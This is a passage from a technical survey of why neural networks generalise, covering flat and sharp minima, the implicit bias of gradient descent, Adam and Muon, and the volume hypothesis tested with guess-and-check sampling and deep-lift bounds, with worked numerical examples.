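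Wen and colleagues proved that both networks are as flat as possible. With squared loss and a perfect fit, the trace is twice the average squared length of the output's gradient. The input's length and the desired output set a minimum length for this gradient, and both networks reach it. For d = 30, both have a trace of 4√31, or about 22.3.

Sharpness predicts generalisation even less well when measured by the largest eigenvalue. With 100 training examples spread evenly over the four combinations, the largest eigenvalue is about 0.22 for the memorising network and at least 3 for the correct one, because examples that share a unit also share steep directions.

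In experiments with d = 30 and 100 examples, SAM found flatter solutions than gradient descent with weight decay did, but SAM's solutions generalised much worse. Wen and colleagues then added a simplified form of layer normalisation, which scales the outputs of the hidden units to a fixed total length. With this change, memorising networks are still among the flattest solutions. SAM nevertheless found networks that generalised almost perfectly, so something other than flatness must have led it to them.

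*Flatness and Generalization* (2026) points out another limit on such guarantees, for functions that depend on only a few directions in the input. A bound that covers every minimum with a trace below some threshold gives no useful guarantee if the threshold is too high. So even where the flattest solutions generalise, moderately flat ones may not.

Flat minima can generalise poorly in convex problems too. In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026) constructed a problem in which each example is a list of about 2ⁿ random zeros and ones, where n is the number of training examples. Each position has a weight that affects the loss only on examples with a one there. With so many positions, there is about a 63% chance that at least one is zero in every training example. The weight at that position has no effect on the training loss, but it can raise the loss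 on half of all new examples.

The construction makes the bad solution flat by keeping the loss at zero until the combined length of the weights that affect it exceeds a threshold ρ. The training loss is then zero everywhere within a distance ρ of the bad solution. Another solution counts as sharp because it lies on the edge of a flat region, where the loss rises immediately in one direction, but its loss is zero on all new examples.

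Schliserman and colleagues also proved that SAM, and a slower version that finds the exact worst point, can end at solutions with high test loss in convex problems where ordinary gradient descent generalises optimally. These worst-case constructions need more than 10³⁰ weights for 100 training examples, and the results for the two algorithms depend on particular step sizes and radii. The first problem also has flat solutions that generalise well. But the constructions rule out a general proof that flatness is sufficient for good generalisation, even in convex problems, which have the simplest kind of landscape.

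High dimension also causes problems in less artificial settings. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer ReLU networks at minima with sharpness of at most 2/η, where gradient descent can settle. It proves that the gap between test and training loss at these minima shrinks to zero as the training set grows, so flatness does imply generalisation here. But with d inputs and n training examples, the worst-case error falls no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). Halving it takes at least 32 times as much data when d = 9, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when d = 99. Networks with small weights avoid this problem.

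The cause resembles the memorising network. In high dimensions, it is easy to find a direction along which only a few training examples exceed a threshold. A ReLU unit with that direction and threshold is inactive on the other examples. Sharpness is averaged over all the examples, so the unit adds little to it even if its weights are large. When Liang and colleagues trained with a high learning rate, such units appeared and the mean squared error was about 1.105. Penalising the squared weights prevented these units and reduced the error to about 0.055. The lower limit on the error applies to the hardest functions in a broad class, so a network trained on photographs may do much better.

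### Better networks at sharper minima

More training data usually improves a network, but it does not make the minimum flatter. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) used the loss landscape of a small dataset to compare networks trained on different amounts of data. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so it is a minimum in their loss landscape. Fan and colleagues estimated the size of each minimum by moving away from it in 500 random directions until the training loss reached 0.1.

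In the landscape of the small dataset, networks trained on all the images had much smaller volumes than networks trained on the small dataset alone, yet their test accuracy was far higher, at 97.7% compared with 67.5%. Random steps from the small-data minima also travelled farther by most other summaries, such as the average distance, so the result does not depend only on how the volume is computed. The smaller volumes are unsurprising, because the better networks must also classify thousands of other images correctly, and many weight changes that would keep the 60 images correct would cause errors on the others.

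Fan and colleagues also found evidence that flat minima generalise better. When they kept the dataset fixed and changed only the optimiser, SAM and small batches led to minima with larger volumes and better test accuracy. Adding images with wrong labels to the training data led to minima with small volumes and poor accuracy, so most sharp minima probably generalise badly. The relationship between flatness and generalisation therefore depends on why the networks differ.

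The link between flatness and generalisation can also reverse within a single run. On modular arithmetic, small networks sometimes fit the training data early but generalise only much later, a pattern called grokking. Fan and colleagues saw the volume shrink steadily as test accuracy rose. They suggest that the final networks are simple in another sense, since earlier work had found that such networks compress well. Flatness allows a network to have a short description, but networks in sharper minima can have one too.

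Results for regularisation are similar. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found that regularised networks were often sharper than unregularised ones, but often had better test accuracy, more reliable confidence estimates and more resistance to corrupted images. They trained ResNets, VGG networks and vision transformers with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM, and compared runs with the same initial weights and data order. They measured sharpness by the average rise in loss after small random changes to the weights, and by two measures that rescaling layers doesn't change.

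Flatter networks did tend to have smaller generalisation gaps among the unregularised networks, but not among those trained with both altered images and SAM. Pooling the groups can hide or reverse a trend that holds within one of them, which is another reason to be wary of a single correlation over many networks.

Part of the difference may come from how confident the network is, because higher confidence lowers sharpness under cross-entropy loss. Regularisation usually keeps a network less confident on the training data, so an overfitted network can look flatter than a regularised one. SAM's effect also seems to depend on the measure, since Foret and colleagues found much lower curvature after SAM and Fan and colleagues found larger volumes.

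In a smaller experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks to separate points on two circles, one inside the other, and progressively narrowed the gap between them. Sharpness rose as the circles got closer, even though every network classified all the test points correctly. The rise reflects the difficulty of the task rather than memorisation. When the classes are close, a network has to place its boundary more precisely, so smaller errors in the weights matter.

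### Cause or symptom

Raw sharpness can't directly cause generalisation, because rescaling the weights can change sharpness without changing any predictions. It is more plausible that searching for flat minima leads training to better functions. SAM is the best evidence for this, since it targets flatness and usually improves accuracy. But SAM also changes other aspects of training, and the experiment with layer normalisation shows that it can find good solutions for reasons besides flatness. In comparisons of learning rates or batch sizes, flatness could accompany better generalisation without causing it, because these settings change both the sharpness and the function the network learns.

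The evidence indicates that flatter minima usually generalise better when networks share an architecture and a training set and differ mainly in how the optimiser searched, and looking for flat minima is a sensible way to train. Flatness is a poor guide to generalisation when the networks differ in regularisation or in the amount of training data.

Even where a proof connects flatness with generalisation, another property may explain the generalisation. For networks without biases, the proof by Wen and colleagues first shows that the flattest solutions have small weights, and then that small weights limit what the network can fit. In the high-dimensional problems that Liang and colleagues studied, small weights were enough for good generalisation, but flatness was not. Flatness may help mainly in networks where it forces the weights to be small.

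## How the optimiser chooses among solutions that all fit the data

An ordinary training loss has no term that favours small weights, yet gradient descent often ends at solutions whose weights are small in some sense. Such a preference in the training algorithm, with no corresponding term in the loss, is called implicit bias. Unlike the limit on sharpness, it appears even with infinitely small steps and no batch noise.

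### One data point

A linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ trained on a single example, with input (1, 2) and desired output 5, fits it exactly whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. With squared loss, the gradient is the error times (1, 2), so every step of gradient descent moves the weights along that direction. A run from (0, 0) can reach only multiples of (1, 2), and the only one that fits is (1, 2) itself. This is the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, the ordinary length of the weight vector. A run from (3, 0) ends at (3.4, 0.8), the solution closest to where it started.

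Now write each weight as a square, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and train u₁ and u₂ instead. If r is the output minus the desired output, infinitely small steps give

du₁/dt = −2r u₁ and du₂/dt = −4r u₂.

Each u grows in proportion to its current size, and u₂ grows at twice the percentage rate of u₁. If both start at α, then u₂/α = (u₁/α)² throughout training. Together with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, this determines where the run ends:

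| Starting value α | Final weights (w₁, w₂) | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.35, 1.82) | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.49) | 0.016 |
| Limit as α → 0 | (0, 2.5) | 0 |

The limit is a sparse solution, meaning some of its weights are zero. Its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights, is 2.5, the smallest of any solution; the norm of (1, 2) is 3. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) proved that the limit has the smallest ℓ1 norm for any number of squared weights, provided that it exists and fits the data.

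At the new input (1, 0), the ordinary linear model predicts 1 and the model with squared weights predicts 0. Both fit the training example perfectly, so there is no reason in the data to prefer either.

### The largest margin

Classifiers differ from this example because logistic and cross-entropy loss keep falling as the weights grow, even after the network classifies every training example correctly. For a linear classifier, only the direction of the weight vector affects which class it predicts, so what matters is the direction that training approaches.

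Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent moves a linear classifier's weights towards the direction with the largest margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. The theorem requires data that a linear classifier can separate, a loss with an exponential tail and a small enough learning rate, but it holds for any starting weights.

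The exponential tail explains the result, because an example with score m, which is positive when the classification is correct, affects the gradient in proportion to about e⁻ᵐ. If two examples have scores of 10 and 20, the first has about 22,000 times as much influence. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary therefore determine the direction almost entirely.

The margin approaches its maximum very slowly. After t steps the loss is proportional to 1/t, but the gap to the maximum margin shrinks only as 1/log t. Halving that gap means squaring the number of steps, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which their theorem does not cover. Between 100 and 4,000 passes through the data, validation error fell from 10.4% to 8.9%, but validation loss rose from 0.55 to 1.18 because larger weights made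 the network more confident in its remaining mistakes.

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, such as ReLU networks without biases. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of its margin, adjusted for the size of the weights, never decreases. Any direction the weights approach satisfies the first-order conditions for a largest margin (the KKT conditions). These conditions guarantee the largest margin in a linear model, but a deep network can satisfy them with a margin far below the largest. For ReLU networks, the proof requires infinitely small steps.

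Preferring a large margin relative to the size of the weights can also lead to different functions in different models. In the model with squared weights, the squared length of (u₁, u₂) is w₁ + w₂, so small trained weights give (w₁, w₂) a small ℓ1 norm.

### Low rank

Researchers often study implicit bias through matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a table. Many completions fit the known entries. Researchers commonly assume that the true matrix has low rank, meaning that a few patterns combine to produce all its rows. Training a product of two matrices, W₂W₁, to match the known entries amounts to training a two-layer linear network. Gunasekar and colleagues found that gradient descent from small weights tended to recover low-rank matrices even when the product could have any rank.

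"Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization" conjectures that, with small enough steps and starting weights, gradient descent on a factorised matrix finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The paper proves the conjecture when the matrices that describe the measurements commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. The result for squared weights is the special case in which all the matrices are diagonal.

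*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) showed that when a matrix is trained as a product of N matrices, each of its singular values σ changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2−2/N) times the slope of the loss in that singular value's direction. With equal slopes, a singular value of 0.1 grows 10 times as fast as one of 0.01 when N = 2, and about 32 times as fast when N = 4. The larger singular values can therefore fit the data while the smaller ones are still close to zero. In experiments on 100 × 100 matrices with few known entries, products of three or four matrices recovered the missing entries much better than products of two.

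With so few known entries, the solutions also had lower effective rank, but higher nuclear norm, than the conjecture predicted. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) then gave a counterexample, a 4 × 4 matrix with six known entries. One completion has rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 400, but training from infinitely small weights reaches one with rank 1 and a nuclear norm of 20,002.

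*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) proved that in some matrix completion problems every norm can grow without limit while the matrix gets ever closer to its lowest possible rank. One example is a 2 × 2 matrix whose first row is (w, 1) and second row is (1, 0), where only w is unknown. At w = 100 its singular values are about 100 and 0.01, so it is nearly a rank-1 matrix, and a larger w brings it closer. A preference for such solutions can't be explained as minimising a norm, because minimising any norm would lead to a smaller w.

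### How far the theorems are from practice

Practical training breaks the assumptions of these theorems. The sparse and low-rank results assume infinitely small steps and need starting weights close to zero. The run from α = 1 in the table shows how much the effect can weaken when the starting weights are larger. The margin results are less sensitive to the starting weights, but they describe a limit that training approaches too slowly to reach. Most of the proofs leave out biases, and the matrix results leave out non-linear units. The theorems are therefore better evidence of the kind of solution gradient descent tends to find than of where a particular run will end.

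### How Adam and Muon measure a step

Gradient descent takes the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of a given Euclidean length. Measuring the step's length differently changes that direction. Adam divides the recent average gradient of each weight by the typical size of that weight's gradients, so weights with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. In the simplest case, Adam uses only the sign of each gradient. Muon, a newer optimiser used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4, works on whole weight matrices. It aims to set every non-zero singular value of the update to 1, so that the update is equally strong in all its directions.

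Suppose the gradient for a 2 × 2 weight matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its singular values are 3, in the direction (1, 1), and 1, in the direction (1, −1). Ignoring momentum and the overall size of the step, the updates are:

| Method | Rows of the update | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3 and 1 |
| Signs only (simplified Adam) | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 and 0 |
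| Exact Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 and 1 |

The difference can change the final solution. In the example with one data point, the two gradients always stay in the ratio 1 to 2. Adam's division cancels this ratio, so both weights move by the same amount at each step. Starting from zero, Adam can fit the data only at (1.67, 1.67), which predicts 1.67 at the input (1, 0). In every other solution, at least one weight is larger than these two.

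*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proves a similar result for classifiers. Adam favours a large margin relative to the largest weight, and Muon favours one relative to the largest singular value in any layer. As in Lyu and Li's result, the guarantee covers only the first-order conditions. The proof also assumes that the direction of the weights converges and that the network is smooth, which excludes ordinary ReLU units.

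The theorem also leaves out some practical details of the optimisers. Adam adds a small constant to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Muon uses a similar constant, and it approximates the singular-value step with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that, with these two features, Muon approaches the same largest-margin direction as gradient descent in linear classification. Late in training, the gradient becomes tiny compared with the constant, so Muon's update becomes roughly proportional to the gradient.

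This result may matter little in practice. With Muon's default constant and number of rounds, logistic loss and inputs of length 1, the proof for Muon without momentum requires a learning rate below about 10⁻⁹, far lower than anyone would use. The two theorems describe different limits, and a practical run may not be close to either.

### Learning everything at once

The order in which an optimiser learns patterns may matter more than the limit it approaches. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent and a simplified Muon (exact, without momentum) in linear networks. Gradient descent from small weights learns one component of the data at a time, strongest first, and pauses near a saddle point before each one. Learning a component of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s. Simplified Muon learns all the components at the same speed,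 so it finishes the weaker ones first, in time proportional to √s. It avoids the saddle points and trains faster, but it doesn't pass through the simpler solutions that gradient descent does.

Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate between seven input and seven output formats through a shared layer, using 14 of the 49 possible pairs. The underlying task was the same for every pair, but the shared layer was large enough to memorise each pair separately. SGD and simplified Muon both fitted the training pairs perfectly. The network trained with SGD also worked on the unseen pairs, and its shared layer had an approximate rank of 4, the lowest the task allows. The network trained with simplified Muon had a higher effective rank and failed on most of the unseen pairs.

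They found a similar difference in a small transformer trained to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. With SGD, it learned to count in steps of −2, which it had not seen in training, almost as well as in steps of 2. With full Muon, it did poorly on steps of −2.

Learning the strongest pattern first can also be harmful. Dragutinović and colleagues added a bright pixel to handwritten digits, whose position revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied mainly on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did, and its best accuracy on images without the pixel was higher. When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger pattern, Muon did better. These small, artificial tasks don't show which optimiser gives better large language models.

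Muon's less concentrated solutions can be more accurate. Stupariu and Manolache (2026), in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, tuned Adam and Muon separately on ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes:

| Network | Accuracy, Adam | Accuracy, Muon | Sharpness, Adam | Sharpness, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGNN | 76.9% | 82.1% | 27 | 129 |
| PointNet | 84.5% | 87.2% | 33 | 714 |
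| DGCNN | 87.1% | 89.1% | 12 | 136 |

The Muon networks were sharper, and most of their layers had higher effective rank, so neither flatness nor low rank explains their advantage. The accuracies are averages over four runs, but each sharpness figure comes from one representative network. Muon did about as well as Adam on one further task with molecules and worse on another.

### The same error from different functions

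In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between the functions that optimisers find when their accuracy is almost the same. They trained four kinds of network with SGD, Adam and Muon to forecast the next day's volatility (how much a price moves) for stocks in the S&P 500, and compared their predictions on 564,795 new observations.

The networks started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order, to separate the effect of the optimiser from chance. In 11 of the 12 comparisons between optimisers, the predictions were 1.3 to 7.8 times farther apart than those from repeated runs of either optimiser alone. The predictions differed by 5–17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. Portfolios built by ranking stocks on these forecasts earned similar returns for their risk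 before trading costs, but the amount of trading they needed differed by up to 58%.

Cortesi and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimiser, so some of the difference may come from those settings. Stock volatility is also hard to predict, and a simple linear model had a lower average error than any of the networks. Many functions can have nearly the same error on such a noisy task, so the effect could be smaller where the data determine the answer more closely.

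### Choosing an optimiser for its solutions

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should choose and design optimisers for the solutions they produce as well as for their speed. In a convex problem with a single minimum, every successful optimiser reaches that minimum, so speed is a reasonable way to compare them. A neural network's architecture can express many functions, and the optimiser affects which of them training can reach in practice. Changing the optimiser may be the easier option when someone fine-tunes a large pre-trained model and can't change the architecture.

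In one experiment, Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how changing one weight affects the gradients of others, gave lower average error over all three tasks than SGD or AdamW (Adam with weight decay), because the network forgot less of the earlier tasks. Shampoo also gave the network's internal representation a lower effective rank, which they think leaves more room for later tasks.

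These examples are meant to illustrate the argument, and it is too early to choose an optimiser from a list of known effects. Gronich and Vardi note that Shampoo, without its running averages, takes the same kind of step as exact Muon. Yet Shampoo lowered the effective rank in this experiment, while Muon raised it on three-dimensional shapes. The effect evidently depends on the task and the details of the optimiser, as well as on the geometry of its steps.

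### When low norm and low sharpness conflict

A single optimiser can also have conflicting biases, such as towards flat minima and towards low norm. In the two-weight network, the flattest minima also have the lowest norm, but this need not hold in the model with squared weights. When that model fits the example with input (1, 2) and output 5, its sharpness is 4(w₁ + 4w₂), which is 40 at the sparse solution (0, 2.5) and 20 at (5, 0). The solution (5, 0) is the flattest, but it has the largest ℓ1 norm of any solution with non-negative weights.

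Gradient descent cannot settle at the sparse solution when the learning rate η is above 0.05, because the sharpness there exceeds the limit of 2/η. With very small steps, a run from u₁ = u₂ = 0.1 ends at (0.16, 2.42). With a learning rate of 0.08, a run from the same start oscillates widely and settles near (3.9, 0.54). Changing only the learning rate therefore raises the prediction at (1, 0) from 0.16 to about 3.9.

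*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (Matveev, Fojtík and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trade-off in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a vision transformer. They trained each network from the same initial weights with full-batch gradient descent at different learning rates η. Below a critical learning rate, the final sharpness and ℓ1 norm of the weights hardly changed with η. Above it, sharpness fell roughly as 2/η while the norm rose. The critical rate was about 2 divided by the highest sharpness that training with infinitely small steps would reach.

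In these experiments, the lowest-norm solutions never had the lowest test error, and some flattening always helped. In several cases test error was lowest at an intermediate learning rate, but not on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss. Rescaling layers can change both norm and sharpness without changing the function. The trade-off between norm and sharpness alone therefore does not show that the networks learned different functions, but the changes in test error do.

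Matveev and colleagues also analysed the model with squared weights and one data point. On average over possible data points, neither the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm nor the flattest one had the lowest expected error on new data. The smallest-norm solution did better than the flattest one in this regression problem but worse in a similarly simple classification problem.

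## What the architecture contributes on its own

Different optimisers tend to reach different solutions, but networks trained with very different optimisers still tend to generalise. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports that, with each of 13 training methods, including two that used no gradients, a VGG network did far better on new data than a linear model.

One way to find out how much the architecture contributes is to replace the optimiser with guess-and-check, which redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. It does this without selecting for flat minima, small norms or large margins. If the resulting networks do well on new examples, the optimiser cannot be the reason.

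The probability that guess-and-check finds a given kind of solution is proportional to the volume of weight space those solutions occupy. According to the volume hypothesis, among networks that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy most of the volume. This volume is the total across all such networks, whereas Fan and colleagues measured the size of the region around a single minimum.

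### Many weights, few functions

Drawing weights uniformly does not mean drawing functions uniformly. Take a network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and no biases, and let each of its four weights be −1, 0 or 1. There are 81 settings of the weights but only 13 different functions:

| Function | Hidden units needed | Settings that compute it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29 |
| ReLU(x), and three more with the sign of x or of the output flipped | 1 | 10 each |
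| x, −x, \|x\| and −\|x\| | 2 | 2 each |
| 2 ReLU(x), and three more with signs flipped | 2 | 1 each |

A hidden unit contributes nothing if either of its weights is zero, which is true of five of its nine settings. Either unit can compute ReLU(x) alone, while the other takes any of those five settings.

Adding one training example, with input 1 and desired output 1, leaves 14 settings that fit. Ten compute ReLU(x), two compute x and two compute |x|, so guess-and-check returns ReLU(x) 71% of the time. This helps if the target is ReLU(x), but if the target is |x|, 12 of the 14 settings are wrong on every negative input. What counts as simple also depends on the architecture, since the straight line x needs more units here than ReLU(x) does.

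In 2019, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued that larger networks have a similar bias. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) summarise the evidence that random weights are orders of magnitude more likely to produce some functions than others, and that a function's probability seems to fall exponentially as its description gets longer.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, use strings of bits to explain why the fall might be exponential. Suppose each string describes a function, and everything after the first end marker has no effect. A random 30-bit string produces a function with a 10-bit description (including the marker) whenever its first 10 bits match that description, so the function's probability is at least 2⁻¹⁰. For a function with a 25-bit description, the corresponding bound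 is 2⁻²⁵, about 33,000 times smaller. The bias comes entirely from the unused bits, because short descriptions would have no advantage if one drew uniformly from the valid descriptions without padding.

A bias in random weights would matter less if SGD favoured very different functions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared the probability that SGD finds a function with the probability that random sampling finds it, given the same training data. The two were closely correlated. But random sampling was too slow to run directly, so the paper estimated its probabilities with an approximation that assumes infinitely wide networks.

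### Guess-and-check on real images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues ran guess-and-check on real images in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) and reported test accuracy comparable to SGD's. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The task was to tell apart two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10, with 2 to 32 training images and 10,000 test images. The training sets had to be tiny because, if a random network has an even chance of getting each label right, it fits 32 labels about once in 4.3 billion guesses.

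LeNet is large enough to fit the training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images, yet the networks that guess-and-check found did much better than linear models and about as well as SGD-trained networks with the same loss. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network lowers its loss without changing its classifications, so Chiang and colleagues normalised each layer's weights before computing the loss and compared only networks within the same narrow range of loss. They acknowledged that SGD would look much better without this matching, because guess-and-check mostly finds solutions with higher loss.

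*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found another problem with the comparison. The study trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. Such large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient almost vanish once the network classifies every training image correctly. SGD then almost stops, with the decision boundary still close to some of the images. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check stayed about the same.

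They also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted the training images perfectly, but further training almost always improved their test accuracy. With so little data, the best solutions evidently occupy only a small part of the volume of solutions that fit. Still, guess-and-check scored roughly 33 percentage points above the chance level of about 50% without an optimiser, compared with 46 for SGD.

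Pakman and colleagues tested whether SGD keeps its advantage with more training examples. Guess-and-check would take too long on 600 images in ten classes, so they estimated the volumes with the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It takes a random walk through weight space, flipping a few weights at a time. Each combination of training and test accuracy has a penalty that grows with every visit and makes the walk less likely to return. After enough steps, the walk spends about equal time on common and rare combinations, and the penalties then measure how common each combination is.

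They applied it to networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1, trained on 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). SGD's advantage over a typical random solution generally shrank as the training set grew. This would explain why earlier studies disagreed, since Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples and the simulations that supported the volume hypothesis used many more. But 600 images is a small training set, and the weights in practical networks are not limited to two values.

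### Counting the copies of a small network

More data should help guess-and-check because each new example rules out some of the wrong functions and none of the right ones. Buzaglo and colleagues turned this into a guarantee for classification. They assume that some small network, the teacher, labels every input correctly. Let p be the probability that random weights make a large network, the student, compute the same function as the teacher. The proof has three main steps:

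1. Guess-and-check needs about 1/p draws on average to reach the teacher's function, which fits any training set. It therefore chooses among roughly 1/p functions at most, all drawn without looking at the data.
2. A function that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of new inputs fits all n training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn).
3. The chance that any of the 1/p functions is this bad and still fits is therefore at most about e^(−εn)/p. It becomes small once n is well above log(1/p)/ε.

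In the exact version, the error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if n exceeds [log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)]/ε. The probability p corresponds to P(h) in the inequality that Wilson uses, but here P comes from the architecture and favours functions that a small network can compute.

To estimate p, Buzaglo and colleagues let each weight take one of Q values, including zero, and give every unit an additional weight that scales its input. The student computes the teacher's function if some of its units copy the teacher's and the rest have a scale and a bias of zero. All the other weights of the switched-off units can take any value. This gives

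log(1/p) ≤ log Q × Σ over layers (connections in the teacher's layer + 2 × units in the student's layer).

A student network with 20 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output has about 2 million weights, each of which can take one of four values. If a teacher network with hidden layers of 20 units can produce the labels, only about 7,200 of the student's weights need particular values for it to match the teacher. About 100,000 training examples then guarantee an error below 10% with 95% probability. Under a bound that counted all the student's weights, the same guarantee would take 28 million examples.

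For real images, nobody knows how small a perfect teacher could be. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their bound would match ResNet-18's 30% error on ImageNet if a perfect teacher with about 241,000 weights existed. That is a strong assumption, since this teacher would label every image correctly with far fewer weights than ResNet-18 has.

### Deep lifts

The proof for multi-layer networks requires weights with a limited number of possible values. If weights can vary continuously, the probability of drawing an exact copy by this recipe is zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solve this problem by counting approximate copies. They draw the weights of a large ReLU network uniformly from all settings between −M and M that match every training output to within a tolerance τ. If a small network also matches the target function closely enough, then with high probability

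risk ≤ wdWD/n, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

Here w and d are the width and depth of the small network, W and D are the width and depth of the large one, and n is the number of training examples. The risk is the probability that the large network's output on a new input is off by more than τ. The constant also grows with the number of inputs and outputs.

The product wdWD comes from counting how many weights an approximate copy restricts. In each layer of the large network, w units copy the small network and the other W − w are spare. The weights between copying units must stay within narrow intervals around the small network's values. Each spare unit has a strongly negative bias and only weak connections from the copying units, so its output is always zero. Its outgoing weights therefore have no effect and can take any value from −M to M. Madhow and Wang call the resulting large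 networks deep lifts of the small one.

With w = 10 and W = 1,000, there are a million connections between two neighbouring hidden layers, but only the 10,000 that lead out of copying units are restricted. The whole network has about wWD restricted connections. If each restriction reduces the volume by a factor of at most q, the deep lifts fill at least about q^(−wWD) of weight space. By the same reasoning as in step 2 above, networks that fit the data but have a risk of t or more fill at most e^(−tn) of it on average. The deep lifts therefore fill more of the space than these networks once tn is larger than wWD log q. Small errors in the weights can grow from layer to layer, so the intervals may have to shrink exponentially as the small network gets deeper. This makes log q proportional to d, which accounts for the remaining factor d.

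For a small network with w = 10 and d = 3 inside a large one with W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about 10 million weights. Doubling W roughly quadruples the number of weights but only doubles the bound. The result therefore helps explain why a large network need not overfit, but not why larger networks often do better, since the bound never improves as W or D grows.

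Madhow and Wang also allow m of the training labels to be wrong. The small network can't fit those, so the proof adds narrow spikes that correct its output at the m points without changing it at the other training points. The bound becomes W(wD + m)d/n, again up to constants and logarithms. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound never falls below roughly W times that share. With 1% wrong labels and a width of 100, this lower limit is already 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, because the risk is a probability.

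### Wider and deeper networks

Both guarantees weaken as the large network gets wider, and sometimes guess-and-check itself gets worse. In the example with 81 settings, ReLU(x) accounts for 71% of the settings that fit the training example. Adding a third hidden unit lowers that share to 56%, because there are more ways to change the output only for negative inputs.

Matrix factorisation uses a product of matrices to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. On this task, guess-and-check provably gets worse as the inner dimension grows, and it can do worse than gradient descent. Each entry of the product is a sum with one term per hidden unit. With many hidden units and random weights, the entries are almost independent, so the known entries carry hardly any information about the missing ones.

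More depth has the opposite effect in this problem. Multiplying many random matrices spreads out the singular values of their product, which brings the product close to low rank. Buzaglo and colleagues saw a similar effect when they sampled linear networks with one weight per input in each layer, for a target that depended on a single input. Networks with two or three layers generalised hardly better than those with one, but deeper networks generalised much better.

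Peleg and Hein found a different pattern on images. Widening the networks improved SGD's accuracy, because SGD found solutions with larger margins, but left guess-and-check's accuracy almost unchanged. Making the networks deeper reduced guess-and-check's accuracy, while SGD's either fell or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, but they do not claim that depth is harmful when there is more data.

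### The preference for low frequencies

The size of the smallest network that computes a function is hard to measure. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, instead used frequency as their main measure of complexity. They gave networks random weights, recorded the output on a regular grid of inputs and broke that output into waves. The score is the average frequency of these waves, weighted by amplitude, so a function that changes sharply between neighbouring inputs scores higher than one that varies slowly. Two other measures, based on polynomials and on file compression, gave similar results.

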